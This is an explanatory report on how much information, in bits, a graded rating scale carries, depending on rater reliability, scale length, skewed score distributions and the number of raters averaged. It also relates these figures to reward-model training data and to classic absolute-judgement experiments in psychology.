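# How many bits a graded rating scale delivers, given how reliable its raters are

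## Rating scales, reliability and bits

A graded rating is a score that a person gives to one item on an ordered scale, such as one to five stars. Teachers, film critics and survey respondents give such ratings, as do the people AI companies pay to judge AI assistants' responses. How much information one rating delivers depends partly on how many points the scale has and partly on who uses it.

The rater guidelines for *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of graded responses from the chip company NVIDIA, include a worked example of scoring helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. A user pastes in a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets a 4. The response "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets a 3, which the guidelines define as mostly helpful with some room for improvement. Someone who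 sees only the 3 learns, at most, which of five possible scores the response received. They learn less if raters give most responses a 3, if the same rater might have chosen 4 on another day, or if a different rater would have chosen 2.

### Bits, entropy and ceilings

Information is measured in bits. A person gains one bit each time a new fact rules out half of the probability (Pinkard and Waller, 2022, *A visual introduction to information theory*). Learning which of two equally likely things happened gives 1 bit. Learning which of four equally likely things happened gives 2, because the possibilities halve twice. In general, an outcome of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, so a rare outcome carries more than a common one.

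Entropy is the average of log2(1/p) over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities p, or H = Σ p log2(1/p). Pinkard and Waller illustrate this with an urn of marbles in four colours. With equal numbers of each colour, the entropy of a draw is 2 bits. If half the marbles are blue, a quarter gray and an eighth each yellow and green, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits, because anyone who guesses blue is right half the time.

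Entropy is highest when every outcome is equally likely, so one rating on a K-point scale can carry at most log2 K bits. This maximum is 1 bit for a two-point scale, 2.32 for five points, 2.81 for seven, 3.32 for ten and 6.66 for the 101 points of a scale from 0 to 100. Doubling the number of points always adds one bit to this maximum. Pinkard and Waller compare a container for information to a one-litre bottle, which may hold only half a litre of water. Similarly, a five-point scale has room for 2.32 bits, but a rating on it may carry less.

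Mutual information measures how full the container is. It is the number of bits, on average, that one variable gives about another; here the variables are the quality of the items and the scores that raters assign. One way to compute it is to take the entropy of the scores and subtract the entropy that remains once the item's quality is known:

I(quality; score) = H(score) − H(score | quality)

*Using Information Theory to Measure Psychophysical Performance* (Stone, 2021) applied this subtraction to people's judgments of which of two faces looked wider. Older psychology papers call the result transmitted information. It is zero when the scores are unrelated to the items, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either the scores or the items.

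Suppose half of a set of responses are good and half are bad, and a rater uses a two-point scale to mark each one as good or bad. A rater who is always right delivers 1 bit per response. One who is right nine times in ten delivers 0.53 bits, and one who is right three times in four delivers 0.19. An error rate of 10% removes nearly half the information because a reader can't tell which marks are wrong.

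### Uneven use of the scale

Even a perfectly reliable rater may deliver far fewer bits than the scale allows, because some scores come up far more often than others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the distribution of human scores from 1 to 5 in SummEval, a collection of graded text summaries. For consistency, meaning that the summary agrees with its source, 89% of the scores were 5. The entropy is calculated below.

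| Score | Share of ratings (p) | Bits when it occurs, log2(1/p) | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 5.64 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 3.84 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 5.64 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.64 |

A consistency score therefore carried at most 0.64 bits, less than the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question, although a five-point scale can carry up to 2.32. A score of 2 would be very informative, but it was very rare. The coherence scores in the same collection were spread over all five points (5%, 14%, 36%, 20% and 25%), with an entropy of 2.11 bits.

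Longer scales also deliver fewer bits than they could. In the human peer reviews that *PRAIB* (2026) took from OpenReview, a website that hosts conference reviews, the scores 3, 5 and 6 made up nearly two-thirds of all ratings on a ten-point scale. The four extreme scores, 1, 2, 9 and 10, together made up less than 3%. The entropy of that distribution is about 2.6 bits, compared with a maximum of 3.32 bits for a ten-point scale. That is roughly the entropy of a six-point scale with every point used equally.

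Some papers divide the entropy by the ceiling and report the result as normalised entropy, from 0 to 1. *Autorubric* (2026) does this for a dataset of 100 conversations whose makers tried to spread the labels widely. Satisfaction, rated on a four-point scale with no label above 33%, has a normalised entropy of 0.98. Response length, where 66% of the conversations are labelled "just right", has 0.79. Entropy therefore falls only a little when the labels lean moderately towards one point, and falls a lot when nearly all of them are on that point.

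A lopsided distribution of ratings may reflect the items rather than a fault in the raters. Perhaps almost all of those summaries really were consistent with their sources. Entropy depends on the items as well as the scale, so it changes when the items change. Wang and colleagues used stronger models to write the responses for the later version of their dataset, and the mean coherence score rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4, leaving less room to tell one response from another.

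### Inconsistent answers and the true score

Raters also answer inconsistently. For example, a rater might score responses that fall equally often into five levels of quality, 0 to 4. At the middle levels, the rater gives the right score 60% of the time, a score one point too low 20% of the time, and a score one point too high 20% of the time. At the two end levels, the rater can err in only one direction and is right 80% of the time. All five scores still come up equally often, so the entropy of the scores is still the maximum 2.32 bits. But the errors leave 1.11 bits of uncertainty about the score even when the level is known, so the mutual information is 2.32 − 1.11 = 1.21 bits. This is about half the maximum, even though the rater is exactly right on 68% of the responses and never off by more than one point.

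Researchers rarely know the right level, so they describe inconsistency through repeated ratings. They start from the true score, which Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define as the expected value of the observed scores over repetitions of the measurement. The true score can differ from the right level. In the example above, a response that belongs at 4 has a true score of 3.8, because the rater can only err downward from 4. Similarly, if a rater always favours long responses, the true score includes that preference. Lee and Harris treat such systematic bias as a threat to validity, which is separate from consistency.

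Each observed score is then a true score plus an error, and if the errors are unrelated to the true scores the two variances add up. Reliability is the share that comes from the true score:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

In the example, the true scores have a variance of 1.70 and the observed scores 2.00, so the reliability is 1.70/2.00, or 0.85. Two rounds of ratings by the same rater would also correlate at 0.85, so researchers can use this correlation to estimate reliability without knowing the true scores. A reliability of 0.85 is good by the usual conventions, and in this example the scale delivers 1.21 of a possible 2.32 bits. A general formula converts reliability to bits, but it requires assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

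Reliability, like entropy, depends on the items being rated. If the responses differ little in quality, true-score variance is small and the reliability coefficient drops, even if the raters are as careful as before. A coefficient measured on a mix of good and bad responses may not hold for uniformly strong ones.

### What each coefficient counts as error

Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, describes reliability as consistency across occasions, editions of a test or raters. Lee and Harris stress that the investigator has to choose among these, and that no choice is right for every purpose. For ratings, the choice determines what the information is about. The true score is a rater's own stable opinion if the same rater repeats the task, and an average over raters if different raters do it. A rater with firm but unusual tastes could therefore deliver many bits about their own opinion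 and very few about the average.

| Coefficient | What it compares | What it counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | The same rater's scores for the same items on two occasions | Changes in the rater's scores from one occasion to the next, but not lasting personal taste |
| Inter-rater reliability | Different raters' scores for the same items | Whatever separates the raters, including lasting differences in taste |
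| Intraclass correlation (ICC), consistency form | Two or more sets of scores for the same items | Differences in how the sets order and space the items |
| ICC, absolute-agreement form | The same | Those differences, and also differences in severity |
| Weighted kappa | Two sets of scores on an ordered scale | Every gap between two scores, with large gaps counting for more |
| Coefficient alpha | Several questions answered in one sitting | Failure of the questions to rise and fall together |

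Test-retest figures can make raters look more consistent than they are, because raters may remember their first answers.

*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) defines the ICC as the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance. The absolute-agreement form counts differences in severity, meaning one rater's tendency to score everything lower or higher than others do, as unwanted variance, while the consistency form ignores them. Suppose one rater gives four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a stricter colleague gives the same responses 0, 1, 2 and 3. The consistency form is 1, because the raters agree on every difference between responses, but the absolute-agreement form is 0.77. Which figure is relevant depends on whether anyone will compare scores from different raters, as happens when a dataset pools ratings from hundreds of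 people. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when they differ.

Weighted kappa suits ordered categories. It compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement expected by chance; 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* distinguishes linear weights, which grow with the distance between two scores, from quadratic weights, which grow with its square. On a 0 to 4 scale, a gap of one point counts a quarter as much as a gap of four under linear weights, and a sixteenth as much under quadratic weights. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends quadratic weights for reliability studies. It also recommends reporting how often each point on the scale occurs, because kappa depends on it. For example, if two raters assigned consistency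 scores at random, in the proportions shown in the table above, they would still give exactly the same score to 80% of the summaries. That percentage would make them look reliable, but their kappa would be about 0.

Coefficient alpha, probably the most familiar reliability figure, is one of several measures of internal consistency. These need only one sitting, because the researcher treats the separate questions of a test as repetitions of one another. A high alpha suggests that the total score would be much the same with a different set of similar questions. Nobody has rated anything twice, so alpha leaves out changes between occasions, and Lee and Harris warn that it will probably overstate reliability for anyone who cares about those changes. Alpha can't be computed from a single score on a single response. When a rater scores one response on several attributes, alpha can rise merely because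 one overall impression influences all the scores.

### Reward models and the worth of a label

Ratings of AI responses mostly serve to train reward models. A reward model is a model that learns from human or AI judgements to score outputs, and its scores then guide the training of another model. It reads a prompt and a response and returns one or more numbers. Wang and colleagues built theirs from an existing language model by adding a layer that outputs five numbers, one for each attribute their raters had scored. Training was by regression: it adjusts the model to shrink the squared difference between its numbers and the human scores. The common alternative starts from choices. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability:

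P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If response A's reward is one unit higher than response B's, a rater has a 73% chance of preferring A. Training raises the probability of the choices that raters made. Only differences in reward affect these probabilities, so the rewards for responses to different prompts have no common zero point.

A choice between two responses carries at most 1 bit, and two scores on a five-point scale carry at most 4.64. Wang and colleagues argue along these lines that scores give a reward model more information than binary preferences do. With either kind of label, an inconsistent rater may deliver far less than the maximum. This raises costs, because a project needs about four times as many ratings if each carries half a bit instead of two bits. *HelpSteer2* used about 1,000 paid raters, had at least three of them score each response, and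 discarded roughly half of the annotations to end up with 21,362 graded responses.

Specialised projects often have much less data. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for the questions that peer reviewers ask about scientific papers. Scoring all 15,500 of their questions by hand would have cost too much, so experts marked 572 question-paper pairs, giving each a yes or no for effort, evidence and grounding. With one set of marks per pair, that is at most 1,716 bits in total. The team then used the reward model to train a question-writing model with 32 billion parameters.

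## Calculating bits from a reliability coefficient

Reliability is a share of variance, and mutual information is a difference between two entropies. For normal (bell-shaped) distributions the two are easy to connect, because the entropy of a normal variable depends only on its variance:

H = ½ log2(2πe × variance)

Suppose a rating X is a true score T plus an error E, both are normal, and the error is independent of the true score. Suppose also, for now, that raters can mark any point on a line instead of choosing from a few scores. Once T is known, the only uncertainty left in X comes from E, so a rating gives this much information about the true score:

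I(T; X) = H(X) − H(X | T) = ½ log2(variance of X / variance of E)

If r is the reliability, the error's share of the variance of X is 1 − r, and so

I(T; X) = −½ log2(1 − r)

Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024), in *On a General Theoretical Framework of Reliability*, derive the same relation from mutual information. They want a reliability measure that runs from 0 to 1, but mutual information has no upper limit, so they rescale it as 1 − exp(−2M), where M is the mutual information in nats (natural-logarithm units; 1 nat is 1.44 bits). For normal variables, this equals the squared correlation. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) notes that the squared correlation between a score and its true score is the reliability. Solving for M and converting to bits gives the formula above.

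| Reliability r | Bits one rating gives about the true score | Bits two ratings of the same item give about each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.16 | 1.68 |

Gaining one more bit requires cutting the error's share of the variance to a quarter. Going from r = 0.6 to r = 0.9 adds one bit because the error share falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Even at 0.9, which most researchers would call excellent, a rating carries only slightly more information than sorting the items without error into three equal groups (1.58 bits).

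If a rater's test-retest reliability is 0.8, one rating gives 1.16 bits about that rater's own stable opinion. If the inter-rater reliability for the same items is 0.5, the same rating gives only 0.5 bits about the quality that raters share.

### Comparing two ratings of the same item

Two ratings of the same item correlate at r if their errors are independent and equal in size. Knowing the first rating then leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance of the second unexplained. The same subtraction of entropies gives

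I(X1; X2) = −½ log2(1 − r²)

At r = 0.8, one rating gives 0.74 bits about a second rating and 1.16 bits about the true score. It gives less about the second rating because that rating also contains error.

The information between two ratings is never more than the information between one rating and the user's preference, even when the distributions are not normal. *How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) uses this fact to study film ratings. A user's first and second ratings both depend on the user's preference and are independent given that preference, so anything the first reveals about the second must pass through the preference. By the data processing inequality, information cannot increase along such a chain. Researchers can therefore estimate the information between two ratings from a table of repeated ratings and use it as a lower bound on the information between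 one rating and the preference.

The five-level rater from the previous section is an example of the bound that doesn't rely on the normal model. One score from that rater gives 1.21 bits about the level but only 0.83 bits about a second, independent score. Under the normal model, the gap between these two quantities is ½ log2(1 + r), which is at most half a bit.

Kluver and colleagues state two large assumptions, that the ratings are independent given the preference and that the same preference produced both. Violating the first is more serious. A rater who assigns scores at random but remembers them perfectly will repeat every one, so the two sets of ratings may share up to 2.32 bits on a five-point scale while containing no information about the rater's opinion. A change of mind between the two sessions violates the second assumption, but it usually just loosens the bound, because it adds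 another noisy step between the two sets of ratings.

Westrin (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability is Robust to Analytic Choice*, tested whether the normal formula misses much in real test-retest data. The study reanalysed 50 measures from laboratory tasks such as naming the ink colour of a printed word. For each measure, it estimated the mutual information between two sessions without assuming a distribution, then subtracted the formula's value, −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between sessions. None of the 50 differences was reliably above zero, and varying the analysis in 24 ways didn't change that. But the samples were small, with a median of about 54 people for most tasks, so the study could typically detect only an excess of about 0.40 bits or more. At the median reliability in these data, 0.615, the formula gives only 0.34 bits. The study therefore rules out a large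 dependence that the formula misses, but not a moderate one, and its data are mostly reaction times and error rates rather than ratings.

### Adding scale points

Real raters have to choose one of K scores. We can model this by supposing that a rater forms a continuous impression, X, and compares it with K − 1 cut points. The score preserves only some of the variation in X.

Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, worked out how to lose as little as possible. Max's problem was converting a continuous electrical signal into a fixed number of levels, but the mathematics is the same. With two levels, the best cut is at the mean. Replacing every value by the average of its half leaves a mean squared error of 0.3634 times the original variance, so the two levels keep 0.637 of it. With five levels the best cuts are 0.38 and 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which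 puts about 11%, 24%, 30%, 24% and 11% of the items at the five points. The share kept rises quickly at first and then slowly:

| Scale points K | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance kept | 0.637 | 0.810 | 0.920 | 0.956 | 0.977 |

The squared correlation between the true score and the K-point score is r multiplied by this share. The impression explains a fraction r of the true score's variance, and the score captures only part of the impression. To turn that correlation into bits, the calculation needs a result for a normal variable paired with one that is not, since a five-point score obviously isn't normal. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (2014) supplies it: if one of the two variables is normal, their mutual information is at least what the normal formula gives for their correlation. Hence

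I(T; score) ≥ −½ log2(1 − r × share kept)

The next table uses this formula to show the minimum number of bits that one score provides about the true score when the cuts are well placed.

| Reliability of the impression | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 7 | K = 10 | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
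| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.42 | 1.53 | 1.66 |

Adding points to a scale is worthwhile only when raters are reliable. At r = 0.6, a five-point scale delivers at least 0.58 of the 0.66 bits available, so a longer scale can add at most 0.08 bits. At r = 0.9, a longer scale can add up to 0.39 bits. Improving rater reliability helps far more than lengthening the scale. A three-point scale at r = 0.9 delivers more bits than a scale of any length at r = 0.7.

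The bounds are fairly tight. In the two-point case, the exact value is 0.35 bits at r = 0.6, which matches the bound to two decimals, and 0.67 bits at r = 0.9, where the bound is 0.61.

Communications engineers found the same pattern when they studied how coarsely a receiver can record a noisy signal. *Capacity of the Discrete-Time AWGN Channel Under Output Quantization* (2008) reports that when the signal has about a third of the variance of the noise (r = 0.24), two levels achieve 68% of the full capacity and four levels achieve 90%. When the signal has ten times the variance of the noise (r = 0.91), four levels achieve 85%, and at a hundred times (r = 0.99), reaching 85% takes eight levels. These percentages are somewhat high for ratings, because an engineer can choose which signals to send, but a rater can't choose how good the items are. For very weak signals, *Asymmetric Quantizers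 Are Better at Low SNR* (2011) reports that a symmetric two-level output keeps 2/π of the capacity, or 0.637, which is the same share the table gives for two points.

The table is easy to misuse because its r is the reliability of the impression before the rater picks a score, whereas a coefficient computed from published ratings already includes the loss from rounding. If two continuous impressions correlate at 0.6, yes/no marks based on them correlate at only 0.41. Putting 0.41 into −½ log2(1 − r) gives 0.38 bits, close to the exact 0.35. Multiplying 0.41 by 0.637 first counts the rounding twice and gives 0.22 bits. So for a coefficient measured on five-point scores, the plain formula approximates the bits in those scores better than the table does. The table is for estimating how many bits a different scale might deliver.

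### Averaging several raters

Stone writes the information in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio, which here is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the errors, or r/(1 − r):

I = ½ log2(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

This is the same formula in another form, and it makes averaging simple. If n raters score the same item and their errors are independent, the error variance of their mean is n times smaller, so the ratio is n times larger. The reliability of the mean is then given by the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in test theory:

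reliability of the mean = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

and the information that the mean gives about the true score is

I = ½ log2[(1 + (n − 1) r) / (1 − r)]

| Reliability of one rater | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 15 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.66 | 2.40 | 2.76 | 3.54 |

At r = 0.5 the expression reduces to ½ log2(n + 1), so 1 rater gives half a bit, 3 give 1 bit, 15 give 2 bits and 63 give 3. *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* explains these diminishing returns with an identity. The rate at which information grows with the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the squared error remaining in the best estimate. Little error remains by the fifteenth rating of an item, so that rating adds much less information than the first.

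Under this model, a project with a fixed budget for ratings always gets more total bits by rating more responses once each than by rating fewer responses several times. With r = 0.5, three ratings of one response give 1 bit about that response, while one rating of each of three responses gives 0.5 bits per response, or 1.5 in total. A project may still want several raters to score some of the same responses, because otherwise nobody can estimate inter-rater reliability or notice a careless rater. It may also need accurate individual scores, for example if the items form a small test set.

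Averaging raters' scores can also make up for a short scale if the raters are a little inconsistent. When an item lies just above a cut point, some raters will put it above and others below, and the split shows roughly where it lies. The mean of three five-point scores has 13 possible values. If the raters are perfectly consistent and share the same cut points, all three scores are identical, so the second and third add no information.

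### When quality is not normally distributed

The true quality of responses may not follow a bell curve. A set could contain mostly good responses and a few terrible ones, or equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

Whether the formula underestimates or overestimates the bits depends on which part of the model fails. *Entropy Inequalities and Gaussian Comparisons* (2022) recounts the classical result that, for a normal signal, normal noise lets through the least information of any noise with the same variance. The formula therefore gives a lower bound when true scores are normal but errors are not. It gives an upper bound when errors are normal but true scores are not.

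The shape of the quality distribution matters more when reliability is high. Suppose half the items are equally good, the other half are equally bad, and the rating errors are normally distributed. At r = 0.5, a continuous rating gives 0.49 bits about quality, close to the formula's 0.50. At r = 0.9, the formula gives 1.66 bits, but the correct figure is just under 1, because whether an item is good or bad is only 1 bit of information.

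When neither part is normal, a correlation alone does not guarantee a minimum amount of information. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) corrected an earlier claim that it does, and showed that the mutual information can be arbitrarily small at any correlation unless something is known about the separate distributions of the two variables.

A simple case shows how this could happen with ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, raters give 0 to the 5% of responses that are broken, and toss a coin to give each of the others a 3 or a 4. The reliability is a respectable 0.71, which the formula converts to 0.89 bits. But the scores carry only 0.29 bits, because they show only whether a response is broken. The reliability is this high because the few zeros are so far from the other scores that they account for most of the variance. The error is smaller for the five-level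 rater, whose reliability of 0.85 converts to 1.37 bits when the correct figure is 1.21.

Such cases are a good reason to look at the distribution of scores before converting a coefficient. Liu and colleagues also point out that relabelling the points of a scale without merging any, say by replacing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 with 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, leaves mutual information unchanged but can greatly change a correlation.

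### Badly placed cut points

The K-level table assumes that raters divide the range of quality about as well as possible, but they needn't be precise. Max also calculated the error for the best evenly spaced levels. With five levels, it is 0.082 of the variance, only slightly more than the 0.080 for optimal spacing.

Badly placed cuts lose much more information. If a two-point scale passes 90% of the items, its share of the variance falls from 0.637 to 0.34, and at r = 0.9 the guaranteed information drops from 0.61 to 0.27 bits. *Information in a discretized normal* (2022) notes that, for a normal variable, using every score equally often requires cuts evenly spaced in percentiles, not in inches or points. This maximises the entropy of the scores, which equals the information they carry about the impression, but it doesn't necessarily maximise the information that noisy scores carry about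 the true score.

A longer scale with fixed cuts can give a less accurate average than a shorter one. *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) gives an example with half the items at 30 and half at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the true average is 45. A two-point scale cuts at 50, and converting its scores back to the original scale gives an average of 50. A three-point scale cuts at 33 and 67, and the same conversion gives 25. Both scales separate the two groups perfectly, so the longer one loses no information. The error comes from treating the labels as evenly spaced measurements.

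If the lower group moves from 30 to 40, switching from a two-point scale to a three-point scale loses information. The two-point scale still separates the groups and delivers 1 bit, but the three-point scale puts both groups in the middle category and delivers 0 bits. Splitting an existing category in two can never reduce information, but this switch moves the old cut.

### Errors that raters share

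The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that each rater's error is independent of the others'. If all raters favour long responses, or the guidelines lead them all to the same mistake, averaging their ratings does not remove the error. A shared error also makes raters agree, which raises inter-rater reliability. *Development of a Short Version of the Visual Function Questionnaire* warns that correlated errors between the questions of a test similarly bias both coefficient alpha and its newer counterparts.

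Suppose the variance of ratings is 40% quality, 10% a preference for length that all raters share, and 50% individual error. Two raters' scores then correlate at 0.5, because quality and the length preference affect both. The formula gives 2 bits for fifteen raters, which is correct for their shared opinion, including the length preference, but they provide only 1 bit about quality alone. An unlimited number of raters would provide 1.16 bits about quality, because averaging removes individual errors but not the shared one. No agreement statistic can reveal the shared error, because it contributes to the raters' agreement just as quality does.

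### Dependence on the items

Reliability depends on the items being rated, so any figure in bits calculated from it does too. If a rater has r = 0.8 on a varied set of items, the true scores have four times the variance of the errors. On a set whose true scores have half the standard deviation, their variance is a quarter as large and equals that of the errors. Reliability falls to 0.5, and information falls from 1.16 to 0.5 bits.

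Westrin discusses the same phenomenon in experimental psychology, where it is called the reliability paradox. Tasks that produce a strong effect in nearly everyone are good for demonstrating that effect, but they measure individuals unreliably because people differ little from one another. Replacing correlations with mutual information did not solve the problem, and there was no reason to expect it to, because both measures depend on variance between people.

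The signal-to-noise form can be used to convert a figure from one set of items to another. If the error variance is the same for both sets, multiplying r/(1 − r) by the ratio of the new set's true-score variance to the old set's gives the new signal-to-noise ratio, from which the bits can be recalculated. The error variance may differ if similar responses are also harder to judge.

### Shannon information and Fisher information

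Questionnaire studies often report an "information" figure, such as 25. This is Fisher information, which measures precision and is not in bits. The bits in this report's tables are Shannon information.

Fisher information comes up mostly in item response theory, a family of models that give the probability of each answer to a question as a function of the respondent's position, θ, on some underlying trait. For a yes/no question, *Selecting optimal screening items for delirium* gives the formula

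Fisher information at θ = a² P(θ) [1 − P(θ)]

where P is the probability of a yes and a describes how sharply that probability changes with θ. With a = 2, a question that a person has an even chance of answering yes provides 1 unit, and a question with a 95% chance provides 0.19. The information from separate questions adds up to the test information, and the standard error of the estimated trait is 1 divided by its square root.

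Fisher information varies along the trait. *Psychometric properties of the cultural mix coping inventory for stressful situations*, a study of physical education teachers, reports Fisher information of 25.4 for a person at the middle of the scale and about 6.7 at either extreme, 2.8 units of θ from the middle. The corresponding reliabilities are 0.96 and 0.85. Shannon information, measured in bits, is an average over the population, so it depends on how many people are at each position.

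Fisher information also depends on the units. Doubling every value of θ reduces it to a quarter. Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024), in *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales*, stress that the scale of θ is partly arbitrary, because any order-preserving transformation of it gives an equally valid model. Such a transformation doesn't change mutual information.

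The two measures can be connected if precision is the same everywhere. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) uses a standard approximation for the uncertainty that remains about θ after the test: a variance of 1/(F + 1/v), where F is the Fisher information and v is the variance of θ in the population. Comparing that with the variance before the test gives

Shannon information ≈ ½ log2(1 + v F)

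With v = 1, the coping inventory would deliver about 2.4 bits if it measured everyone as precisely as it measures people in the middle, and about 1.5 bits if its precision were what it is at the extremes. For the simple model rating = true score + error, F is 1 divided by the error variance, and the approximation is exact.

*Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025) examines three ways of averaging F when precision varies and finds that none of them determines the reliability of the scores. For example, a test may be extremely precise at a level of ability that almost nobody has. One of the 889 datasets in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* had an estimated reliability of −0.31, below the theoretical minimum of zero. The paper compares this result to a constructed scenario in which the test was precise at ability levels very far from those of the people taking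 it.

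## Experiments and re-rating data that measured bits directly

Some researchers have computed bits directly from tables of answers, without using a reliability coefficient. Psychologists began doing this in the early 1950s, soon after information theory reached their field. They asked people to identify tones, tastes or positions one at a time, with nothing to compare them to, and called the task absolute judgement. Later researchers applied the same calculation to ratings of food and films.

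### From a confusion table to bits

Irwin Pollack ran one of the first such experiments, on pitch. Listeners heard one tone at a time and answered with the number that stood for it. They could take as long as they liked, and Pollack then told them the right answer. The set contained between 2 and 14 tones. The results of such an experiment fill a confusion table, which counts how often each tone received each answer. In this invented example, a listener hears each of four tones 100 times:

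| Tone | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The listener uses all four answers equally often, so the entropy of the answers is 2 bits. Knowing which tone the listener heard leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer for an outer tone and 0.92 bits for a middle one, or 0.70 on average. The transmitted information is therefore 2 − 0.70 = 1.30 bits. The listener is right 85% of the time, but the answers carry only as much information as an error-free sorting into 2^1.30, or about 2.5, equal groups.

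Pollack's listeners never confused two or three tones, so their answers carried all the available information. Mistakes were rare with four tones, frequent with five or more, and very common with 14. A set of 14 tones offers 3.8 bits, but as the number of tones grew, the transmitted information levelled off near 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones without error.

Other psychologists found similar limits for other attributes.

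| What people judged | Most bits transmitted | Equivalent number of error-free levels |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of an arc (fixed chord) | 1.6 | 3 |
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 | 4 |
| Size of a square | 2.2 | 5 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 9 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | 10 |

Across all the attributes that psychologists had measured by 1955, people's judgments conveyed an average of about 2.6 bits, equivalent to 6.5 levels, with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits. Some people do much better, such as musicians with absolute pitch, who may identify 50 or 60 tones, or nearly 6 bits.

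All these figures measure information about which stimulus the experimenter presented. Rating an essay or a film has no correct answer of this kind, so the figures at best indicate how finely people can place things on a scale.

The pointer experiment is the most relevant to scale length because Harold Hake and Wendell Garner varied the number of possible answers separately from the number of positions. They showed people a pointer at one of 5, 10, 20 or 50 positions between two markers. In one version people could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in the other they could name only the positions that occurred. The transmitted information was almost the same in both versions, even when people had 101 possible answers for only five positions.

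### Judging an item against the previous one

Spacing the tones further apart hardly raises the limit for pitch. When Pollack changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20, the transmitted information changed by only a few per cent. Similarly, a person who can identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another can't identify all ten when the experimenter mixes them.

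Under the model rating = true score + error, doubling the spread of the items would add up to one bit if the error stayed the same size. The results of these experiments don't fit that prediction, so the error must have grown with the range. The same could happen with ratings. The earlier method for converting a reliability from one set of items to another assumes constant error variance, so it may overestimate the bits when the new set is more varied than the old one.

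Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater proposed an explanation in 2005. In their model, people compare each tone with the previous one rather than with a lasting internal scale of pitch or loudness. They judge the difference between the two tones and use it, with the previous tone's correct number, to work out an answer. If the error in judging that difference is proportional to the range of the whole set, spreading the tones out increases the steps and the errors by the same proportion, so the information stays the same.

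An account of this kind also predicts that answers depend on what came just before. Garner's figure of 2.3 bits, from an experiment on loudness, takes into account both the influence of the preceding judgement and differences among listeners. If a dataset doesn't record the order in which each rater saw the items, analysts can't correct for the preceding judgement, and its effect becomes part of the error.

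### Items that vary in several ways

People transmit more when the stimuli vary in more than one way, but less than the sum of the separate capacities.

| Combined judgement | Sum of the separate capacities | Bits transmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position of a dot in a square | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Loudness and pitch of a tone | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Saltiness and sweetness of a solution | about 3.8 | 2.3 |

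Pollack and Lawrence Ficks used sounds that varied in six attributes, which were frequency, loudness, rate of interruption, the fraction of time the sound was on, total duration and location. Each attribute had five possible values, which makes 15,625 different sounds, or 13.9 bits. Listeners rated each attribute separately and transmitted 7.2 bits in all, about 1.2 bits per attribute. In a second test, with eight attributes that had two values each, they transmitted 6.9 of a possible 8 bits. A listener can therefore transmit far more information through several crude judgements than through a single fine one, even though each crude judgement is less accurate than it would be alone.

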